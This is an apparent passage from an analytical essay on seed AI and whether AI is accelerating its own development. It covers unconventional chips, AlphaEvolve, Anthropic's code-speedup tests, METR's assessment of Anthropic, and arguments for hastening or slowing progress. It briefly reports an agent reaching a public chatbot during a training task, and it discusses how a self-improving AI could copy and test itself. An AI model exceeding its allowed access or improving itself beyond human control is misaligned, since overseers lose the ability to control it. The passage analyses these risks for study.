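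The reply is weaker for machines that work on different principles. An analog chip's results don't exactly match a digital one's, so the test has to allow for errors, and someone has to determine how many a model can tolerate. Loihi 2 needs a different model, not a translation of an existing program, and finding and training a good one takes more experiments on the computers that are in short supply. AI could help with that search too, but the search would still take computing and time.

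New hardware also has to be manufactured, and rewriting software doesn't build factories. Forethought expects chip production to be the last of the three loops that AI automates, because it requires physical work throughout the supply chain and progress in robotics has been relatively slow. AI may also improve software for existing chips as much as for new ones. A system that can rewrite a program for unfamiliar hardware can probably improve the version that runs on GPUs, and a laboratory can use those improvements the same day.

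### Would brain-like hardware lead to a different kind of AI?

Each kind of computer runs some programs more efficiently than others, so new hardware could affect what sort of AI people build as well as when they build it. GPUs suit language models, which mostly multiply large matrices. Neuromorphic chips would suit networks in which few neurons are active at once, and thermodynamic chips would suit models that rely on random samples.

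Bostrom thought that research on the brain could have a similar effect. *Superintelligence 27* describes his concern that people trying to copy a human brain in software might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Sandberg also reasoned in 2010 that if what AI research lacks is insight, brain research might supply it, and human-level AI would then arrive while hardware was still scarce.

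However, neuromorphic AI and neuromorphic chips do not depend on each other. A GPU can simulate a network modelled closely on the brain, and Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip, has run an adapted language model. So far, developers of unusual chips have mostly adapted existing kinds of model to run on them. Un-0, Unconventional AI's image generator, is an exception, but nothing suggests that a model of this kind could do research.

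Some of these machines would make it harder for a seed AI to copy itself and test changes. Digital programs can be copied exactly, so a self-improving program can save its old version and test a thousand variants on identical machines, where any difference in results comes from the changes it made. An analog chip stores each weight with some error, and the errors vary from one chip to the next. Two copies of the same model would then behave slightly differently, and the program would need more tests to distinguish an improvement from variation between chips. A model that had learned by adjusting the physical properties of one chip might be impossible to copy accurately.

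A seed AI could avoid this problem by keeping its source code and an exact copy of its weights in ordinary digital memory, and using the analog chips only for bulk arithmetic. It would still depend on a von Neumann machine to read and rewrite its own design.

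## Can better research methods and tools bring it sooner?

Programming tools and research methods are a faster kind of indirect work than hardware, because a laboratory can use a better program as soon as somebody writes it but has to wait years for a new kind of chip. Yudkowsky planned to use them to bring seed AI sooner, long before anyone had a useful language model.

### The Plan to Singularity

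*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky announced on 1 January 2000, works backwards from a finished seed AI to the tools it would need. The first two were Flare, a programming language, and Aicore, a framework that would let ordinary programs do some simple reasoning. Programmers would use Aicore to find bugs and translate code between languages. Yudkowsky expected this to save companies enough money for an industry to grow around Aicore. Because Aicore worked on source code, the industry's improvements would also bring it closer to working on its own code.

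The most important step was a "self-optimizing compiler", an idea Yudkowsky credited to Dan Clemmensen. Unlike an ordinary compiler, it would understand the logic of a program, so it could turn machine instructions back into readable source code and rewrite them, including its own. He expected the result to be "a superbly optimized design" but not a wholly new one. A separate research project would still have to build the seed AI, on a rented supercomputer if necessary.

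For hardware, the plan was still mainly to keep people buying faster chips, because the cost of a chip factory kept doubling. Yudkowsky also thought manufacturers could already fit a thousand simple processors on one chip, but didn't because nobody knew how to program them. His compiler would divide existing programs among the processors. He left such chips out of the schedule because they would take too long to develop.

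Flare was the part that people started. According to the Singularity Institute (2001), it would store programs, their data and ideally their running state in XML, a format that lets anyone attach new labels to an item without disturbing the rest. An AI could label a piece of code "sorts the names", for example, and use the label when it later revised the program. In *Goals of Flare* (2001), the institute predicted that Flare would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language".

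The Flare project began in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, according to KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001). The Singularity Institute had not finished the language's specification but hoped to begin coding in late August. That month, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare", though he still thought the language was necessary. Flare seems never to have become usable.

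Parts of the plan look right in hindsight. AI became a programming tool that companies pay for, and chips with thousands of simple arithmetic units are now standard. But language models learned to program from ordinary code, so they didn't need Flare's labels, and programmers learned to use the new chips without a self-optimising compiler.

### Faster code

The simplest way to get more from existing chips is to improve their kernels, the small programs that do the heaviest arithmetic. Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices, each with n rows and n columns. Each of the n² numbers in the answer depends on a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other. If the kernel fetches these from memory every time, it reads 2n³ numbers. If it works on square tiles of b × b answers, it can use each number b times, so it reads only

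2n³ / b.

With n = 4,096, tiles of 128 × 128 reduce the total from 137 billion numbers to about 1.1 billion. Larger tiles reduce it further until they no longer fit in the chip's fast memory. The best choice depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices, so engineers write rules for choosing tiles. Finding good rules can take them months.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for such rules automatically. A person marks the parts of a program that the system may change and supplies a function that scores each version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve then picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with some earlier programs and their scores. A language model writes a change, and the system applies it, scores the new program and adds it to the database. The database keeps a variety of programs because a mediocre one may lead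 to a better one later. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar loop to change its own scaffold, whereas AlphaEvolve works on whatever program its user supplies.

The table gives the main results for Google's own computing.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for choosing tiles in a kernel used to train Gemini | Rule written by experts | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
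| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Rule already in use | 0.7% of Google's computing recovered |
| Attention kernel for running a widely used model | Code already optimised by a compiler | Kernel 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Highly optimised design | Unnecessary bits removed |

The first result is the closest to self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to write its changes. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes they had collected from real use to search for a rule, and the other half to test the winning one. Google DeepMind (2025) also reports a 23% faster kernel and a 1% cut in training time. These figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time, since running 23% faster removes 19% of the kernel's time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would then have shortened training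 by only about 5%. Both figures are Google's own, and outsiders can't easily check them.

The circuit result is less impressive than it sounds, because design tools later in the process also found the same simplification. The job-assignment result is more convincing, because Google measured the gain after using the rule across all its data centres.

If effective compute is growing tenfold a year, a 1% cut in training time brings progress forward by about a day and a half. Such gains multiply, so a hundred of them would make training 2.7 times as fast, if that many remained to be found. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months. They also found that AlphaEvolve worked less well with only a small language model, so a better Gemini should improve AlphaEvolve. The recursion is weak because people still choose the problems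 and write the scoring functions.

AlphaEvolve can also discover algorithms. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. A computer can check all these answers automatically, and AlphaEvolve is designed only for problems that allow this.

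### From 3 times faster to 52 times faster

Anthropic has reported much larger gains on a task of its own. Its paper *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

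Since the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the models got much better at optimising code. It doesn't mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and this code must have had a lot of room for improvement. By contrast, AlphaEvolve's 23% gain was over a rule experts had already tuned. The estimate for people also doesn't show how much someone could speed up the code in several weeks instead of several hours.

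The task also leaves out most of what a seed AI would have to do. Someone else has decided what model to train and how to judge the result, so Claude doesn't have to find a training method that produces a more capable model. The model is small, so many of the difficulties of training across thousands of chips don't arise.

### Automated experiments and better tests

An AI that can choose and run experiments could help with some of this missing work. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well can a weaker model supervise a stronger one? The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. The score was the share of a gap that they closed,

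(result − weak model's score) / (best score − weak model's score),

where the best score is the strong model's when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 and the best score was 80, a result of 75 would close 75% of the gap.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, with about $18,000 of computing. If each person worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents achieved more per hour. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

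How much such agents could help bring a seed AI sooner depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that big ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents could do a lot of that work, but doing it faster may not help much if a seed AI needs another big idea.

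Better tests would help both AlphaEvolve and the Claude agents. One improvement is to run a short test first. Suppose a full test takes 100 hours of computing, and a one-hour test can rule out 90% of proposals. Each proposal then takes an average of 11 hours instead of 100, so the same computers can try about nine times as many. AlphaEvolve uses a series of increasingly difficult tests for this reason. But the short test may reject a good idea or favour a bad one. AlphaChip's scoring formula, for example, rated the AI's layout above a better human one.

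A good test can also become a training task. AlphaEvolve may need thousands of attempts to find a good program. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next language model to do directly what the current one can do only with such a search. This would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too, but they don't report having tried it. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster a whole laboratory works when its tests improve.

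### Why a large gain can shrink

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of a gain in writing code reaches the finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

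The increase was smaller for measures closer to finished software. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

| Measure | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to "weak links", the steps that still depend on people. Someone has to review the new code, combine it with the rest and prepare a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which corresponds to ρ = −3 in the constant-elasticity function. With equal weights and unchanged human effort, 2.8 times as much code would then give only 1.24 times as much output. An unlimited amount of code would give 1.26 times as much. (Their own model has several stages, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

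The extra releases may not have been worth much either. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

These results come from observing developers who chose to use AI, and experiments are becoming harder to run. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19%. METR (2026) tried a newer experiment, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made the measured benefit too low, and that developers were getting more help from AI by early 2026.

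An AI laboratory might do better than the average developer on GitHub. The study doesn't cover private company software, which includes most of the code that laboratories use to train models. A laboratory also doesn't need to attract app users, and it can use AI for the weak links. Anthropic has an automatic reviewer that reads proposed changes, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. But Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. The compute bottleneck would also remain.

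### Methods compared with hardware

Methods are usually quicker and cheaper to try than hardware.

| | Methods and tools | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time before use | Days for a better kernel, months for a change that needs a new training run | 18 to 36 months to design a leading-edge chip, then more to manufacture it |
| Cost | Thousands of dollars for a small search, far more for tests on large models | $600 million or more to design a leading-edge chip |
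| Copying | Almost free for anyone who has the code | Requires factories or a supplier |

A single new chip could bring a larger gain than a single new method. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gain in computing saves about a year, while a 10% gain in efficiency saves only about 15 days. But a better research method can keep helping because it speeds up the search for later improvements.

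The seed AI in the earlier example is four years away at tenfold growth a year. If software contributes a threefold gain each year and chips the rest, a tool that permanently made software progress 10% faster would save about two months. A tool could do this by making a fifth of the research work 1.8 times as fast, provided the rest of the work could keep up. That is a small saving, but several such tools could together save as much time as a new kind of computer, and laboratories could have them sooner. For someone trying to hasten a seed AI now, work on methods therefore looks more promising than work on hardware.

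How far a method spreads depends on what its users have to copy. Google published AlphaEvolve's design, programmers elsewhere have written open-source versions, and Google Cloud markets the system to other businesses. But a rule for choosing tiles on Google's chips may be of little use on other companies' chips, and a copy of AlphaEvolve is limited by the language model and tests its owner can supply.

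Companies can also restrict the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions safeguards on the development of frontier language models. According to a passage quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, the first version of the *System Card* described measures to make Claude less effective at such work, including building training systems and designing AI chips. Anthropic revised this description within two days. Such restrictions could keep the best research tools inside a few laboratories. The tools would then bring the first seed AI sooner only if one of those laboratories was going to build it.

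## How close are today's laboratories to a seed AI?

Outsiders rarely see how much AI speeds up the work inside a laboratory. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let the nonprofit METR examine its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, though Anthropic removed most of the details needed to check it.

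### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training records, staff numbers and figures on how much Anthropic used its own models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

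Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

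The calculation includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it had data on newer models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that someone who saw only the released models could read the rise as a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after. With the newer models included, a lasting change in pace looks more likely.

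### Other readings of the same scores

The confidence interval allows for error in each model's score, Brinsa explains, but not for METR's choices in fitting a trend to the scores. To combine benchmarks into an index, METR has to assume how the difficulty of their tasks varies. Going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is a small improvement if the last tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, and a large one if they are much harder. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

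Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The comparison also depends on the earlier period, when Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow. As an invented example, suppose the index rose 10 points a year in that period, when 13 would have been normal, and then rose 19 points a year. The later rate would be 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only about 1.5 times the normal one. METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

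Besides the index, METR drew on intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

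Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, since all the published estimates are above 1. But without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the speedup is modest or dramatic.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff have not agreed on a figure. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

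If that is right, software progress must have sped up by more than total progress. Suppose growth in training compute supplied half of the earlier progress, roughly as Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, and still supplies the same amount. If total progress has risen from 1 to 2, software's part has tripled from 0.5 to 1.5. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8, software's part would be only 0.7 without it. AI has then made software progress 1.5 / 0.7, or about 2.1, times as fast.

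The table repeats this calculation for the range that METR would not find surprising, with the same 80% share throughout.

| Total progress (earlier rate = 1) | Software progress (earlier rate = 1) | Speed-up of software progress due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.8 |

If software efficiency used to triple every year, progress at three times that rate would mean a 27-fold gain each year. A gain that large is hard to believe without a measurement. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would test the claim, but could not publish them.

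A feedback loop well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration could produce a speed-up of this size. A loop with a strength of 0.53 eventually makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.53)), and then the pace levels off. But a stronger loop that had only just started might also have doubled the pace by now. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

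Some critics think the acceleration has more to do with money. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, notes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that inference compute, the computing that runs finished models, matters as well as training compute. Anthropic uses it for engineering, experiment design, data generation and analysis, and every leading laboratory has expanded it enormously since the period METR used as its baseline. Ball also mentions sceptics who observed that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

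This doesn't really contradict METR. A language model can help with research only by running on computers, so a company that uses more AI labour spends more on inference. But the source of the speedup affects whether it can continue. If the pace doubled because Anthropic ran ten times as many agents, the next doubling might need ten times as many again, and the acceleration would last only as long as the company could pay for it. If each agent became more capable, progress could keep accelerating on the same computers.

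### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded the answers as very weak evidence.

Even an accurate poll would not imply that the company was improving its models 12 times as fast. If labour increases 12-fold and computing stays the same, the constant-elasticity function with equal weights gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times if ρ is −1, and 3.5 times if ρ is 0. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But each of those experiments may have to wait for a training run, and many will produce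 nothing useful.

People may also work faster without producing much more of value, since AI makes it easy to do things that were barely worth doing. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

The earlier claim that AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on one straightforward reading, the claim means the AI tools are as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. It calls this very unlikely.

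Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions of their own productivity, but it can overstate the gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as they had a few years earlier, which Anthropic thinks almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with this conclusion. He assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old, but the GitHub data give reason to doubt this, because lines of code there rose far more than releases did.

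### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic's public claims have been more cautious than METR's. In its Risk Report of August 2026, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, that version put Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup at just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

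In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's formal early-warning threshold. A few days before METR published the review, Anthropic amended the filing for its stock-market listing. Ball quotes the amended filing as saying that the company "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". After reading the review and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already met that definition. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*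 (2026).

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so their accuracy depends on how well the models judge what leading a project means.

If the index measures the human effort that the work would otherwise have taken, handing over 26% of the work would let the same staff do 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as much. If AI has contributed more than that, the rest must come from helping people with the other 74%. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly almost automated it by the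 end of that year. But a laboratory presumably hands over the easiest work first, so the remaining work may take longer to automate.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

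In November, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at that level, and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, falls below it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined High as equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reserved a higher level, Critical, for fully automated AI research. OpenAI's definition of High therefore describes a system well short of a seed AI.

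The laboratories have no common scale for these claims. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own scores over time. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the scores because OpenAI calculates them with internal code.

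### Weak and strong recursion

Ball calls it weak recursion when AI helps people build better AI, and strong recursion when AI builds its successor by itself. He considers weak recursion normal in history. Iron Age metalworkers, for example, used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion, as far as anyone knows, has never happened. Even people don't do it, because they pass on knowledge to their children but don't design their children's brains.

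Ball argues that METR's assessment is good evidence of weak recursion, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. Even if Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks, he suspects that researchers usually specify those tasks, following objectives set by managers and executives. METR's findings from inside the company support his view. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

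People may not need to specify tasks so carefully in future. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public. Choosing which model to build next is still a much less specified problem than an open-ended coding task, which comes from someone who wants the code.

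Ball's distinction is useful, but some cases fall between the two kinds. When Claude leads a project under supervision, the supervisor might check every important decision or just approve a summary at the end. Ball wants people to keep control in fact as well as in name, but we can't tell whether they do from the share of projects that Claude leads.

Weak recursion can also lead to very fast progress, and the feedback can become self-sustaining while people still do part of the work. AI is a more versatile input than iron or railways because it can help with almost every step of making its successor, including coming up with the ideas. Ball himself thinks weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has. METR (2026) made a related objection to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, arguing that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly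 accelerate research before automating all of it.

### Who does each part of the work?

A laboratory and its models together meet all seven requirements for a seed AI. The table shows roughly how they divide the work today.

| Requirement | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the design | Writes most of the code | Decide what agents may change and when to train a new model |
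| Model of the design | Reads the code and the results of experiments | Judge what the results mean for the next model |
| Skill at proposing changes | Suggests and carries out many experiments | Choose the main directions |
| Evaluator | Runs tests and reviews code | Choose the tests and decide which results matter |
| Goal | Follows instructions | Set the company's priorities |
| Memory | Keeps notes and records | Remember what nobody wrote down |
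| Computing power | Makes programs run faster | Buy chips, build data centres and raise the money |

AI has taken over the most work in the first and third rows, but even there, people still decide whether a new model will exist. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. A seed AI that depended on either company would have had to wait. But people do not always control what an AI can access as well as they control its training. In one of the incidents before OpenAI's pause, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

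The evaluator is probably the most important gap. AI agents can run a benchmark thousands of times, but it is hard to tell whether a high score means a better model. Even with access to the company's data and help from its specialists, METR's estimate of how fast the models were improving ranged from 1.3 to 3. A model that had to choose its successor by itself would face the same uncertainty, and every mistake would affect later models.

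In A-Evolve-Training, AI agents trained a puzzle-solving model for four rounds without human intervention, covering several rows of the table at once on a small problem. No laboratory has reported doing this with a frontier model.

### Is the "self" a model or a company?

By Yudkowsky's original definition, a seed AI rewrites its own code and architecture. None of Anthropic's models does this. When Model 3 finished training, it could help with the work on Model 4, but Model 4 needed its own training run and Model 3 stayed as it was. The company is what lasts from one model to the next, with its code, records, computers, staff and money. The goal also belongs to the company, since people decide what to train each new model for.

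The "self" in self-improvement therefore describes Anthropic better than any of its models. The company studies its own methods, changes them, tests the results and uses each model to help make the next. It was doing most of this before AI was much help, though more slowly. If its pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be improving its models at 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. It would probably make little important progress without people, because AI can't yet make the main contributions to training by itself.

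The boundary of the self-improving system could be drawn more widely still, to include the chip factories, investors and decades of published research that Anthropic depends on. This is close to Hanson's view that the whole economy improves itself. But a growing share of recent progress may be staying inside companies. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly to keep competitors from using it, and it has the only copies of its newest models. If private methods and models now produce most of the gains, a single company matters more than Hanson expected.

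Anthropic has a large staff and an enormous supply of computing, so we can learn almost nothing from its progress about how small a self-improving system could be. It also takes months to produce each new model. As AI takes over more of the work, though, a laboratory could become a seed AI without any single model learning to rewrite itself. If its models, code and computers could keep producing better models at the same pace without the researchers, together they would be a seed AI in every respect except size.

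## Should indirect work be hastened or held back?

Someone who can speed up work on chips or research methods has to decide whether a seed AI should come sooner. The main reason to hurry is that people are dying of diseases that AI might cure. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The main reason to hold back is that nobody yet knows how to make sure a system far more capable than people does what they want, and building it sooner leaves less time to find out.

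### Differential technological development

Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development in 2002 and expanded on it in *Superintelligence*. He advised slowing down dangerous technologies, especially any that could destroy humanity, and speeding up those that protect against such dangers. This answers the objection that any technology people can build will eventually be built, because the order in which technologies arrive would still matter. A vaccine, for example, is more useful if it arrives before an epidemic.

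Suppose that a dangerous AI is C years of work away at today's pace, and a reliable way to control it is S years away. If a new tool makes the first kind of work c times as fast and the second kind s times as fast, the control method arrives first only if

S / s < C / c.

If C is 8 and S is 10, the control method arrives two years too late. A tool that makes everything 1.25 times as fast changes the dates to 6.4 and 8 years, so the control method is still late. To reverse the order, the tool must speed up safety work more than 1.25 times as much as it speeds up the rest. There is no obvious reason a faster general-purpose chip would do that.

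A general speed-up may even widen the gap, because faster computers don't help legislators pass laws or the public reach a decision. If 4 of the 10 years are work of that kind, the control method takes 4 + 6/1.25, or 8.8 years, and arrives 2.4 years late instead of 2.

Some indirect work is hard to classify. A better way to judge whether a new model is an improvement would help developers catch dangerous changes, but it would also supply the part a seed AI most lacks.

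### Bostrom on faster hardware

Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* that faster hardware progress was probably bad for humanity in the long run. It leaves less time to solve the control problem, and it encourages brute-force methods, which may produce systems that their makers understand less well and find harder to control. Language models are some evidence for the point about understanding, since people can't read their weights like ordinary code.

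He allowed that the conclusion could be wrong if other dangers were great enough. Humanity faces some risks, such as asteroid impacts, for as long as it lacks the means to prevent them. A well-controlled superintelligence might provide those means, so getting it sooner would reduce the total risk. But the risk from AI itself comes mainly from the transition to superintelligence, and hurrying the transition does not reduce that risk.

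Better methods could also intensify competition between AI laboratories. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* points out that AI's dependence on computing power currently restrains this competition, partly because laboratories have to wait for new chips. If software alone could drive rapid progress, those delays would disappear. Companies might then believe they had to rush or fall behind, and the leading company could gain a great deal of power before regulators reacted.

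### Existing people and future people

Bostrom also pointed out that the answer depends on whose interests count. What he called the person-affecting perspective counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever happens. The impersonal perspective also counts people who might come into existence, and there could be an enormous number of them.

About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent nearly all these deaths if it went well and would kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay would then benefit people alive today only if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The research tool from an earlier example, which brought a seed AI forward by two months, would save about 10 million people if all went well. It would do more harm than good if losing two months of safety work raised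 the chance of disaster by more than about an eighth of a percentage point.

These figures assume that AI would end death almost immediately, which is about the most favorable assumption for haste. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the thresholds would also halve.

From the impersonal perspective, delay matters very little compared with the risk of extinction. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that if the aim is to maximise total wellbeing, reducing that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

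The two perspectives disagree about a delay of fifty years, but not necessarily about a short one. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. On the generous assumptions above, a two-year delay would be worthwhile for existing people if it lowered the risk by at least 1.5 percentage points. The case for such a delay fails if the risk is already below 1.5 percent, or if laboratories would waste the time.

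### Does an early start make the change more gradual?

A subtler case for haste relies on the hardware overhang. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that starting sooner would make a slow transition more likely, because less unused computing power would have built up. People could then get used to AI as each new system improved only slightly on the last.

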